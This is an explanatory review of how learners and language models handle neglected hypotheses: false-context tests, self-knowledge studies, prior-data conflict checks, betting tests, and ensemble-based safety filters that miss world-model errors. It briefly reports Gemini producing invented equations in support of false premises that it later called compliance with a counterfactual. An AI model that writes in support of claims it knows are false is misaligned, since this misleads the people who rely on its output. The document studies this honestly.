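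In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that if one model both judges a video and looks up evidence about it, its first impression may bias how it reads that evidence. They use separate models for the two jobs and a small third network to combine the verdicts. Their system was more accurate than the next best method by 0.7 percentage points on one dataset and 2.3 on another. However, it also selected video frames in a new way, so the gain may not come from separating the jobs.

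### Accepting false context

In May 2024, a search engine advised users to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. It was repeating a forum joke and a satirical article. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) uses this case to introduce the opposite of rejecting what is true, in which a model accepts a false source that contradicts its own knowledge.

The GRACE test keeps the question fixed and changes only the context given with it. The context may be correct, lack the fact needed for the answer, replace that fact with a false one, or contain both the true and the false version. The researchers also asked each question without context to find out what the model knew. On questions that each model answered correctly without context, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave the right answer only 8% of the time when the context was wrong, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 12% of the time.

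The models still had the knowledge. When a system first had them write down what they knew about the facts in the context and then used these notes to answer, the figures rose to 67% and 32%. The models also didn't always fail by accepting the falsehood. In 267 failures examined more closely, Llama repeated or invented a wrong answer in only 20% and gave no answer in about two-thirds.

Pham and Tran apply the log-odds rule to the choice between context and memory. When the two conflict, the odds compare "the context is right" with "the model is right", and the prior depends on how often contexts are right where the system is used. A method with a fixed preference for one source ignores that frequency. Suppose that always following the context earns 60 points per 100 questions when contexts are right and loses 60 when they are wrong. The average score is 48 if 90% of contexts are right, but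 zero if only half are. On GRACE, each of the thirteen existing methods did well with either right contexts or wrong ones, but not both.

One of these methods, AdaCAD, gives the context more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. However, the amount of change does not show whether the context or the model is wrong. With wrong contexts, the measure of change averaged 0.375 when Llama knew the right answer and 0.367 when it did not. On the questions Llama knew, AdaCAD answered 70% incorrectly, compared with 20% for the unmodified model. Similarly, a model's surprise at a headline is evidence that the two conflict, but does not show which is out of date.

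A model that seems to accept a falsehood is sometimes just going along with the prompt. *When models know better* reports an informal test in which Gemini was given three false premises in academic language, including a circle with four corners. It supported all three with invented terminology and equations. When the experimenter then asked direct questions in the same conversation, it answered correctly and described its earlier text as "compliance with a counterfactual framework". Three prompts are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a model can write in support of a claim it would reject if asked directly.

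Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns developers that if a prompt claims "Crabs are fictional and have never existed", the model may fall back on its training data. Gemini models can therefore reject a claim that conflicts with their training data, whether the user presents it as a thought experiment or as news.

### Could training against manipulation make disbelief worse?

Developers train models to resist deception, such as false claims from users or instructions hidden in web pages. Whether this training contributed to Gemini's disbelief is conjecture, but the odds calculation indicates how it could have.

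The model in the earlier example considered forgery nine times as probable as a late date, and it considers each further article half as probable under forgery as under a late date. If training against manipulation raised the odds of forgery to 27 to 1, the model would need five further articles instead of four before it favoured the real date. That small delay is worth accepting for some protection against fraud. Training would do much more damage if it taught the model to treat surprising details as signs of manipulation. The model would then move from the bottom row of the earlier table to the top row, where each true article makes it more confident of a forgery.

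The available evidence gives this conjecture little support. In one experiment, the Google DeepMind researchers swapped the responses to prompts where either the Gemini response or the original Olmo response was a refusal. In another, they swapped those where either response mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Neither swap changed date confusion more than the researchers would expect from the amount of Gemini data. But refusing a request is a different skill from judging a document, and only 210 of the 10,000 prompts involved a refusal. A better experiment would fine-tune the same model with and without training against manipulation, then give both versions genuine and forged news from after the model's cutoff.

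A model can become better at resisting falsehoods without becoming less open to the truth. Sun and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 was better than Llama 3 8B both at resisting false evidence and at accepting accurate evidence. The ability to tell good evidence from bad helps a model do both, whereas greater suspicion of all evidence helps it resist false evidence but makes it worse at accepting accurate evidence.

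### What models believe about themselves

In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that usually supplies the answer. The models identified their family correctly but not their tier or version. A low prior on the right answer explains this well, since a model's pretraining data predates its release and so rarely contains its name.

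Their estimates of their own ability are harder to explain. Recent models underestimated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Variengien then gave the models web access and coding tools so that they could test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came when a model discovered its training cutoff and reasoned that it must have been released after that date.

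These were quick experiments, but the effect of the cutoff date suggests that the prior against high ability was not overwhelming, since an overwhelming prior should have kept the estimates from moving. The models could use a date to work out which product they might be, but they made little use of their own test results. They may not have known how to convert success on a few tasks into an index score, which would be a problem with interpreting evidence. Variengien suspects that models base their views of themselves more on information about earlier models in their pretraining data than on their own behaviour.

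It is also unclear whether these answers express beliefs. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is in a conversation. With the template, the models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases such as "I feel". In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the internal activations that brought the disclaimers back when the template was absent. The parameters were the same throughout, so the change in self-description did not come from a change in what the models had learned. Estimates of ability might depend less on formatting than disclaimers do, but an experimenter would need to check.

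Evidence that models can inspect their own internal states is also weak. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. The results were "fairly messy", and other factors could account for much of the apparent introspection.

### Telling the explanations apart

A stated disbelief can have several causes, and each suggests a different test.

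| Possible cause | What to expect | A useful test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low prior on the truth | Enough good, independent evidence changes the answer | Supply evidence that the user could not have forged |
| Misread evidence | More evidence of the same kind does nothing or backfires | Ask how probable one item would be under each hypothesis |
| Instruction-following | The answer changes with the instructions | Change the instructions and keep the evidence fixed |
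| Role-play | The model answers correctly outside the story | Ask directly in a new conversation |
| A habit of expressing doubt | The model voices doubt but acts on the right date | Look at its search queries and other actions |

Karpathy's search tool comes close to the first test, but it does not fully separate a low prior from a trained habit of deferring to tools. An experimenter could separate them by having the search tool return plainly false results. A model that weighs evidence should hesitate to accept these results, while one that defers to tools would accept them as readily as true ones. Experiments that measure evidence weight directly can make such comparisons more precise.

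A model's answers to questions about the date also depend on both what it expects of the world and how far it trusts the user. A picture could separate the two. Suppose someone edits a photograph of a dog to give it a fifth leg, and a model counts four. If the model correctly counts the legs of an invented five-legged creature, its vision is good enough and the familiar shape of a dog is probably overriding what it sees. If it miscounts those legs too, poor vision is the simpler explanation.

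Causal rules allow a similar check. A valve might burst only when the pressure is high and the seal is cold. An agent that considers only single causes will try high pressure with a warm seal, then a cold seal at low pressure, and conclude that neither is dangerous. The experimenter can then tell the agent that some failures need two causes at once. If the agent goes on to test the combination in a simulator and finds the rule, it was able to learn the rule but had left out the hypothesis. If it still fails, the problem is how it gathers or interprets evidence, and adding the hypothesis will not help.

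## How to detect a hypothesis the model has left out

In the example of the valve with two causes, the experimenter knows which rule the agent is missing. Usually nobody knows the true hypothesis, so people have to infer from indirect signs that one is missing. The model may fit the data badly, several models may disagree about what comes next, or a model's beliefs may respond oddly to evidence. Each of these signs can be absent when a hypothesis is missing, and even when one appears, it may not show which hypothesis is missing.

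### Comparing the data with the prior's forecast

A learner's prior and hypotheses together assign a probability to every possible set of data before any arrive. This is called the prior predictive distribution, and in 1980 the statistician George Box proposed checking it against the observed data. If the data fall in a group of outcomes whose total probability was very low, the prior or the hypotheses are probably wrong. For example, if a robot's prior puts all its probability on its valve being sound, the predicted probability of three or more bursts in 20 uses is 1.1 in a million, so three bursts are a good reason to reconsider that prior.

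Box's check barely distinguishes an excluded hypothesis from one with a near-zero prior. If the robot had given "faulty" a prior of one in a million, the probability of three or more bursts would have been 1.9 in a million. The check would have raised almost the same alarm as when "faulty" was excluded, but only a robot with the one-in-a-million prior can recover by collecting more data.

The check also tests the prior and the model together. *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) explains how to test them separately. If a valve bursts independently at a fixed rate, the order of the bursts gives no information about that rate beyond what their number gives. Given three bursts in 20 uses, all 1,140 possible orders are equally probable whatever the rate, and only 18 of them have the three bursts in a row. Seeing three in a row would therefore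 cast doubt on the assumption of independence, and changing the prior over rates would not help.

The observed number of bursts tests the prior. Evans and Moshonov published a test in 2006 for prior-data conflict, the statistical term for a clash between the prior and the data. It calculates the prior predictive probability of a burst count no more probable than the observed one. As data accumulate, this probability approaches the total prior probability of all parameter values whose prior density is no higher than that of the true value (Evans and Zheng 2026, *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*).

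Suppose the robot's prior density falls steadily as the burst rate rises, with 1% of its probability on rates above 1 in 5. If the true rate is 1 in 5, the test result approaches 1%. If the prior covers only rates below 1 in 100, the result approaches zero. The test estimates how far out in the prior's tail the true rate lies, without requiring us to know that rate. It assumes that some fixed burst rate is correct, so it doesn't help when the model cannot express the truth.

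Evans and Zheng consider a defective prior much easier to replace than a defective model. The same omission can be a defect of either, depending on how someone set up the problem. If the robot's list contains only "sound", the model is defective because it lacks "faulty". If the model allows every burst rate but the prior gives no weight to the high ones, the prior is defective.

Other checks look for a particular kind of omission. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) places the prior in a larger family of priors. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) adds a parameter α to the prior and calculates the score, which is how fast the log-probability of the data changes as α moves from its current value. For the robot that is certain of "sound", α can be the weight moved to "faulty". The score at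 α = 0 is then the likelihood ratio minus 1, or about 183,000 for three bursts in 20 uses. A high score points to the kind of hypothesis that is missing, but the check only covers kinds that somebody thought to test for.

Yang and colleagues also split the evidence on influenza severity by source and check whether the parts agree. A similar check would help the robot that cannot tell a faulty valve from a broken sensor. If the sensor reports three bursts and a camera records none, the conflict suggests that one of them is faulty.

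### Checking the model after it has learned

Many statisticians prefer to check a model after updating it. In a posterior predictive check, they use the updated beliefs to simulate new data, and calculate how often the simulated data depart from the model at least as much as the real data do. The method's weakness, as *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) explains, is that it uses the data twice, first to update the learner's beliefs and then to judge whether the same data are surprising.

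Suppose the robot believes that the average gas pressure is 10 bar, with a standard deviation of 1 bar. It takes ten readings, each with noise of 1 bar, and they average 14 bar. Under its prior, the probability of a deviation that large was about 1 in 7,000. But if the check measures how far the average reading lies from the pressure the robot now believes in, Hjort and colleagues' formula gives a p-value of about 0.33, which looks unremarkable. With plenty of data or a vague prior, this p-value approaches one half whatever the readings are.

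To correct this, they calibrate the result by simulating many data sets from the prior, calculating the p-value for each, and reporting how often it is as low as the real one. In the pressure example, this again gives about 1 in 7,000. The method takes a lot of computation because each simulated data set needs its own posterior and simulations.

The outcome also depends on which feature of the data the statistician checks. In 1882 Simon Newcomb made 66 measurements of the time light took to travel about 7.4 kilometres, and two were far too low. A check on the smallest measurement shows that a normal distribution does not fit. A check on the symmetry of the middle measurements gives a p-value of 0.21, and an earlier analysis concluded from a similar value that chance could easily explain any asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether 0.21 is surprising without calibrating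 it first.

Posterior predictive checks work much better when the learner cannot adapt. The robot that considers only burst rates of 0.001 and 0.01 becomes almost certain of 0.01 after four bursts in 20 uses. At that rate, four or more bursts would occur in about 1 in 23,000 runs of 20 uses. Even a check that fits and tests the model on the same data exposes this error, because no hypothesis in the class fits the data well.

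*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) compares the ordinary posterior with a predictively oriented one, which can settle on a mixture of hypotheses. A clear difference between the two suggests that the true hypothesis is not in the model class. In a study that used the travel times of seismic waves to map what lies underground, a visual comparison of the posteriors could reveal that the model had the wrong sensor locations.

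The two posteriors would differ sharply for a fair coin if the learner allows only a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. But for the robot with burst rates of 0.001 and 0.01, both posteriors would settle on 0.01 when the true rate is 0.2, because no mixture of the two rates predicts better than 0.01 alone. Comparing the posteriors would therefore miss the error, although simply counting bursts would reveal it.

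### Betting against the model

A robot in use produces data continuously. If somebody runs an ordinary significance test after every use and stops at the first significant result, false alarms become far too common. Betting tests avoid this problem.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes how to test a hypothesis by betting against it. A bettor starts with £1 and stakes all their money on each observation. Before each one, the bettor chooses the payoff for every possible outcome, as long as the average payoff would be at most £1 per £1 staked if the hypothesis were true. The bettor's wealth is an e-value. If the hypothesis is true, no strategy has an expected profit, so *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) treats large winnings as evidence against it.

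Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the bettor's wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) gives the usual application, which is to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level if wealth ever exceeds 20. The bettor may check after every observation and stop at any time.

When there is a definite alternative, the best bet pays the likelihood ratio. A bettor who thinks that the valve bursts on one use in five therefore multiplies the stake by 200 after a burst and by 0.80 after a use without one. Three bursts in 20 uses give

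200³ × 0.8008¹⁷ ≈ 183,000

If the valve were sound, the chance of ever becoming that rich would be at most 1 in 183,000.

The alarm works even for a robot with a prior of zero on "faulty". That robot's probability for "sound" is still 100% after the three bursts, but the bettor does not use its prior. The bettor does not need to know the right burst rate either:

| Burst rate the bettor expects | Wealth after 3 bursts in 20 uses, starting from £1 |
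| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | £0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | about £860 |
| 1 in 5 | about £183,000 |
| 1 in 2 | about £970 |
| An even spread over all rates | about £42,000 |

A successful bet is evidence that "sound" explains the reports badly, but it does not identify the missing hypothesis. In the table, bettors with four very different guesses all win enough money to reject "sound", and the only one who loses expects even fewer bursts than "sound" predicts. A bettor who thinks that the valve is sound but a broken sensor reports a burst on one use in five would make exactly £183,000 too.

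To test a whole hypothesis class, the bettor plays a separate game against every member and reports the lowest wealth. The robot in the earlier example considers only burst rates of 0.001 and 0.01, and four bursts have occurred in 20 uses. A bettor who expects bursts in 1 of every 5 uses now has about £46 million from the game against 0.001 and £5,300 from the one against 0.01. The e-value against the class is therefore 5,300, while the robot assigns 99.99% probability to 0.01. This method has less power against a large class, since some member will often fit the data fairly well.

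The KL divergence determines how fast the money grows. When the valve is faulty, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth rises by 0.88 nats per use on average, enough to reach £20 in about 3.4 uses. A smaller error takes much longer to find. If the valve really bursts once in 500 uses instead of once in 1,000, even a bettor who knows the true rate needs about 7,700 uses on average to reach £20.

### When an ensemble agrees on something false

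Neural networks seldom come with a prior that anyone can check. Engineers often train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, and use the spread between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. This is ensemble disagreement. Its main weakness follows from an identity for squared errors:

average error of the members = error of their mean prediction + spread around that mean

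Disagreement between models measures only how much their predictions differ, so it can miss an error they all share. Suppose five networks trained only on records of sound valves forecast a 0.08% to 0.12% chance of a burst. For a faulty valve, each forecast is about 20 percentage points too low, but the forecasts differ by at most 0.04 points. Training more networks on the same records would not help, because none of the records include a faulty valve.

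*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a simulated car. Its world model compresses each image of the scene into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the car's action. A safety filter uses the prediction to score the car's ability to avoid a collision, and takes over the steering if the score falls too low. Cao and Bansal trained the model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times as fast as it had been in training.

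One existing filter, UNISafe, uses ensemble disagreement as its warning signal. When a car entered a slippery zone, the disagreement did not change significantly, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. Maps of the disagreement at different positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the slippery zone and the rest of the area.

A filter called ACoFi checks whether successive safety estimates are consistent with each other, but the car crashed with this filter too. The estimates came from training inside the faulty world model, so they could be consistent and still be wrong.

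The world model's prediction error, by contrast, rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. Cao and Bansal's own filter measures this error by comparing the latent state the model predicted with the one inferred from the next image. It collects these errors and sets a radius that should cover most of them. It then searches within that radius of the next prediction for the least safe state, and intervenes if that state looks too dangerous. With this filter, the car turned away in time.

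The radius changes as errors arrive. In the robot-arm experiments that followed, the filter was designed to cover 80% of errors. Each error outside the radius raised the coverage setting by four percentage points, and each error inside it lowered the setting by one. A few errors in a row outside the radius therefore made the filter much more conservative, up to a maximum radius that the researchers had set from earlier runs.

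The first of these experiments used a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When they made the model's predictions worse by changing its time scale or delaying its observations, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had the fewest failures in that condition, but its ensemble raised so many alarms that the arm often stalled before finishing. Ensemble disagreement, which was too low in the car experiment, was too high in this one.

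Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded successes and failures in 480 runs and counted the failures each filter prevented. When a replay jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe detected the unfamiliar action and prevented many failures. The new filter also prevented many. When the observations were ten frames old, the best existing filter prevented half as many failures as the new one. In the delayed run that Cao and Bansal examined closely, the ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold even though the predictions were wrong.

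This is good evidence that observed error can reveal what ensemble disagreement misses, but the method has important limits. Cao and Bansal's theorem bounds how often errors fall outside the radius, but it does not bound accidents. With the settings used in the hardware experiments, errors can fall outside the radius on up to 45% of steps, plus an amount that shrinks over time, and this bound holds with a probability of at least 75%. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter starts to intervene. The filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others.

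A large error can also be due to chance. In the tomato experiment, the prediction error jumped when the tomato bounced around in the pan, which is hard for any model to predict. If the model gives probabilities, a betting test can allow for such noise by checking whether errors are larger or more frequent than those probabilities imply.

Most importantly, the filter can react only after a prediction has failed. The car's first errors on the slippery surface were harmless, so it had time to turn. For the valve, the first large prediction error is the burst itself, so the filter would react too late to prevent it.

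### Imagined futures that return to familiar ground

Ensemble disagreement can fail even when it correctly identifies an unfamiliar situation at the start. Many agents plan with a world model that predicts dozens of steps ahead without new observations. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested how well disagreement tracks the error in these predictions. The experiments used the type of latent model found in Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, on four simulated movement tasks, with a separate ensemble of five networks to measure uncertainty.

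One experiment started the model from familiar and unfamiliar states and had it predict 50 steps ahead. Running the same actions in the simulator and comparing body positions gave the true error. From unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, even as the predicted body positions moved further from those in the simulator.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's imagined states drift towards parts of the latent space that training covered well. The ensemble's predictions agree there, but the real body is in a different state. By contrast, an older type of model that predicts positions and speeds directly became unstable in unfamiliar states, and its uncertainty stayed high, which at least gave a warning.

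The imagined sequences also overestimated rewards, probably because the agent performed well in many of the familiar states. An agent that plans with such a model could therefore be too optimistic and too confident. The evidence for the attractor comes mainly from plots of the model's movements, and Berger and colleagues describe those findings as observations, not definitive results. They suspect that solving the problem will require changing the latent models, not just improving uncertainty estimates.

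### Measuring a language model's prior

An experimenter can estimate a language model's prior by varying the amount of evidence. The experimenter asks for the probability of a hypothesis after k independent pieces of equally strong evidence, converts the answers to log-odds, and fits

log-odds after k pieces = a + bk

The intercept a estimates the prior log-odds, and the slope b estimates the evidence weight the model gives to each piece. With the valve, four learners would respond to a series of bursts as follows:

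| Learner | Probability of "faulty" before any burst | After 1 burst | After 2 bursts | After 3 bursts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior of 1 in 100 | 1% | 67% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| Prior of 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 4% | 89% |
| "Faulty" excluded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even prior, but treats each burst as ten-to-one evidence for "sound" | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

After one burst, the last three learners all assign a high probability to the valve being sound. Only further bursts show that one has a low prior on the true hypothesis, one has excluded it, and one updates incorrectly on the evidence. Similarly, Gemini 3's doubts about the year could have come from a low intercept or a slope with the wrong sign.

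The straight line is an approximation. In the work on belief dynamics by Bigelow and colleagues, the log-odds changed less than proportionally to the amount of evidence. A line fitted only to large amounts of evidence would overestimate the prior, so the experimenter should also query the model before giving any evidence.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of design to real biology, using hypotheses about the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and links between genetic variants and traits. A model estimated the probability of each hypothesis after seeing 0 to 16 related experimental results. Its estimate with no results is its prior.

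Igoe and colleagues tested whether the updates were the right size by comparing them with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported. If a model doubles its odds, the actual odds of support should double too. They summarised the comparison as a slope that should equal 1. This slope measures how far the outcomes justified the updates, whereas b measures how far each piece of evidence moved the model.

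Every model overreacted, with a slope below 1. The lowest slope was 0.13, for Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large. The highest was 0.89, for a version of the same model that Igoe and colleagues had trained to give accurate probabilities. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in between. On average, more evidence still moved every model towards the right answer.

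Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also started from priors that were too low. They had useful knowledge, since they ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones fairly well, but their stated probabilities scored no better than answering 50% every time. By design, half of the hypotheses were supported, yet telling the models to use a 50% prior made their probabilities only modestly more accurate.

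These experiments show that the measurement is possible, but they provide little evidence about near-zero priors because none of the hypotheses was designed to be improbable. Overreaction to evidence could even hide such a prior from an experimenter who looks only at the model's final answer. If a model gives "faulty" a prior of one in a million but multiplies every evidence weight by eight, a single burst will raise the probability of a fault to nearly one.

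### How firmly a model holds a belief

Two models can give the same probability but update differently on new evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separate what a belief predicts from how many observations it is worth. They use coin tosses, for which the correct answer is known. A learner with a uniform prior forecasts heads at 50% whether it has seen one head in two tosses or 20 heads in 40, but the next toss should move its forecast much further in the first case.

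They gave each model a set of tosses, added 16 new ones and measured how strongly its final forecast depended on each set. If a is the effect of the old proportion of heads and S the effect of the new one, the old belief is worth

w = 16 × a / S

observations. After 64 tosses, an ideal learner has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w = 64.

The nine open-weight models had between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. When the prompt listed all 64 tosses, the models treated them as worth between 20 and 53 tosses. When it gave only the totals, they treated the same evidence as worth between 9 and 151 tosses. Larger models were no closer to 64. The wording of the question also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B revised a rate given in the prompt when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, but not when asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses.

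Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate their evidence again from the text each time instead of keeping a count. Their best support comes from three of the models that, when they reasoned before answering, wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67, whether they were given as totals or as a full list. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were close to 64 in both formats, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the full list.

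Editing some models' internal activations changed their beliefs. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the edit produced the intended forecast, but 16 new tosses removed most of its effect, while an unrelated passage of the same length did not. In Qwen3.8-27B, the edited belief lasted about as well as one formed from real tosses.

A test of whether a model has neglected a hypothesis should vary the amount of evidence while keeping its format fixed, and then be repeated in another format. Otherwise, a change in wording could look like a change in the model's prior. An answer of 1% is also not enough by itself, because it could be a loose guess or a belief that the model will hardly revise.

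### Small probabilities that look like zero

A language model may never output a hypothesis even though it gives that hypothesis some probability. Language models usually write by choosing each next word, or part of a word, at random according to its probability, but many systems first discard the least probable choices to avoid strange text. A common cut-off keeps the most probable words until their total probability reaches 95% and discards the rest. If a model gives "sound" 99% and "faulty" 1%, the system keeps only "sound". Someone could ask a thousand times without seeing "faulty" and wrongly conclude that the model had excluded it.

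An experimenter can avoid this by turning off the cut-off or reading the probabilities before it is applied. If the experimenter instead asks the model to state a probability, the answer may be rounded. Igoe and colleagues found that models used fewer than 100 distinct values when stating their probabilities in text, so a stated 0% may stand for one in a thousand or one in a million.

Even without a cut-off, repeated sampling is a slow way to measure a small probability. Suppose a laboratory wants to confirm that a valve bursts no more than once in 1,000 uses. At exactly that rate, the chance of no burst in N uses is 0.999ᴺ, which falls to 5% at N = 2,994. The laboratory needs about 3,000 uses without a burst before it can reject higher rates with 95% confidence. Twenty uses without a burst rule out only rates above about 14%.

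If about 3,000 sampled answers from a model never contain the word "faulty", the probability that the model will produce it is probably below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the probability is below one in a million would take about three million samples, and no number of samples could prove that it is exactly zero. Giving the model evidence is much more efficient, because three bursts multiply the odds of "faulty" by eight million and can make a tiny prior easy to see. But the experimenter has to know which hypothesis to ask about and check that the model isn't just playing along with an imagined scenario.

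### Limits of detection

An observer can seldom work out a model's assumptions from its beliefs alone. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, proved that almost any pattern of beliefs could come from a Bayesian learner with a wrong model. The only condition is that the prior be a mixture that gives positive weight to the learner's average posterior. When the number of possible states is finite and each has a positive prior, essentially any pattern of beliefs meets this condition.

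Suppose a robot starts with a 1% probability that its valve is faulty but ends up at 70% on average, even though only one valve in a hundred is faulty. With a correct model, its posteriors should average 1%. The robot could still have followed Bayes' rule if its model underestimated how common its readings are. It could have expected readings like these only 1% of the time, and expected all other readings to lower the probability to 0.3%. Its expected posterior was then 0.01 × 70% + 0.99 × 0.3%, or about 1%, which matches its prior as Bayes' rule requires.

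The theorem has an exception for quantities without an upper or lower limit, where a posterior cannot have heavier tails than the prior. If a Bayesian learner gives a hypothesis a probability above zero after seeing evidence, its prior cannot have excluded that hypothesis. If the probability stays at zero, the learner may have excluded the hypothesis, given it a tiny prior or misread the evidence. Experimenters can do better than the theorem suggests when they choose the evidence and know how strong it is.

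Detection is hardest when two hypotheses differ only in situations that nobody has observed. Suppose the valve bursts only at high pressure with a cold seal, and the robot has never tried this combination. A world model that leaves out the danger will predict every use so far as well as the true model does. Its prediction errors will therefore look normal, and a bettor who knows the truth will make no money betting against it. The models in an ensemble might happen to disagree about the untried combination, but the data don't guarantee this.

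More experience may not help if the learner's own choices keep it from seeing the informative cases. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba studies decision-makers who compare their current model with a rival. They can keep a wrong model even when the rival is correct and they have infinite data. Whether they do depends on how accurately the wrong model predicts the outcomes they end up observing, and on how tightly their prior is concentrated around those outcomes.

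A learner can look for informative cases by choosing the experiment it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Igoe and colleagues tested this with their trained models. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information on average, compared with at most 0.062 when they simply asked a model to choose and 0.023 for a random choice.

Choosing experiments by expected information gain works only for possibilities to which the learner gives a non-negligible prior. If the robot gives "faulty" a prior of 1%, a perfect test for a fault has an expected gain of 0.08 bits. With a prior of one in a million, the expected gain is 0.00002 bits, and with a prior of zero, it is zero. By the robot's own calculation, the test would then not be worth even a small effort. Someone who doubts the robot's model would have to choose the experiment. With a pressurised valve, the most informative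 experiment may also be the most dangerous.

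## Safe exploration when the model leaves out the danger

Unlike a learner that only observes, an agent that acts influences the evidence it receives, so a wrong belief can keep it from taking the actions that would correct that belief. It may avoid a harmless action because it expects disaster, in which case more experience may never reveal the mistake. It may also take a disastrous action because it expects no harm, and not survive to learn from it.

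### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Consider a robot that can run its valve at low or high pressure. The valve actually bursts on 5% of uses at either pressure, and for now a burst is only a nuisance. The robot wrongly assumes that high pressure makes a burst ten times as likely, and it considers two hypotheses:

| | Burst rate at low pressure | Burst rate at high pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth (excluded) | 5% | 5% |
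| "Weak" valve | 5% | 50% |
| "Strong" valve | 0.5% | 5% |

High pressure gets more work done, so the robot uses it whenever it thinks the chance of a burst at that pressure is below 20%. If it starts 99% sure that the valve is weak, it uses low pressure and sees bursts on 5% of uses, exactly as the "weak" hypothesis predicts. The chance that luck will ever lead it to try high pressure is at most about 0.5%. If it starts 99% sure that the valve is strong, it uses high pressure, also sees bursts on 5% of uses, and almost certainly keeps that belief. Two robots with identical valves can therefore become certain of opposite beliefs about the valve's strength, and checking their forecasts against their own data would reveal nothing wrong with either.

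Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, give the general rule. A passive learner settles on its pseudo-true hypothesis. For a learner that acts, the KL divergence that counts is an average over its actions, weighted by how often it has taken each one:

K(θ, σ) = Σₓ σ(x) D(truth after action x ‖ hypothesis θ after action x)

Here σ(x) is the fraction of the agent's actions that were x. In the valve example, each use at low pressure favours "weak" by 0.07 nats on average, and each use at high pressure favours "strong" by 0.49. If the first robot had used high pressure more than about one time in eight, it would have switched to "strong". Its predictions for low pressure would still have been wrong, because neither hypothesis is true.

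If the frequencies of an agent's actions converge, they must converge to an equilibrium, where the actions produce data that support the beliefs behind them. An agent can keep switching between two actions when each produces evidence in favour of the other. Esponda and colleagues show that the frequencies converge in some of these cases but not in all.

One of their examples of such errors is a teacher who does not understand regression to the mean. Pupils who do unusually well tend to do worse next time, and those who do unusually badly tend to improve. A teacher who praises good results and criticises bad ones may therefore conclude that criticism works better than praise.

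The theorem has two limits that matter for safety. It assumes that the agent gives some probability to everything it might observe, and it describes the long run, which an agent that destroys itself never reaches.

### Dogmatic priors

An agent can get stuck even when its prior includes the truth, which the robot's prior in the pressure example did not. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, an idealised agent that gives positive weight to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1.

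"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic prior" from any computable policy, however poor, and a small number ε. The prior mixes two components in the ratio 1 to ε. In the larger component, the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but any departure from it brings zero reward forever. The smaller component is an ordinary prior over all computable environments.

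With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that disobedience leads to what Leike and Hutter call hell. It therefore values any departure from the policy at less than 0.01, and it obeys as long as it expects the policy to earn more. While the agent obeys, both components assign the same probability to everything it sees, so experience leaves the odds of hell at 100 to 1.

In one example, the agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it keep following a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, even though random guessing would get half. An agent that cares only about the next reward would abandon this policy, because a threat to later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

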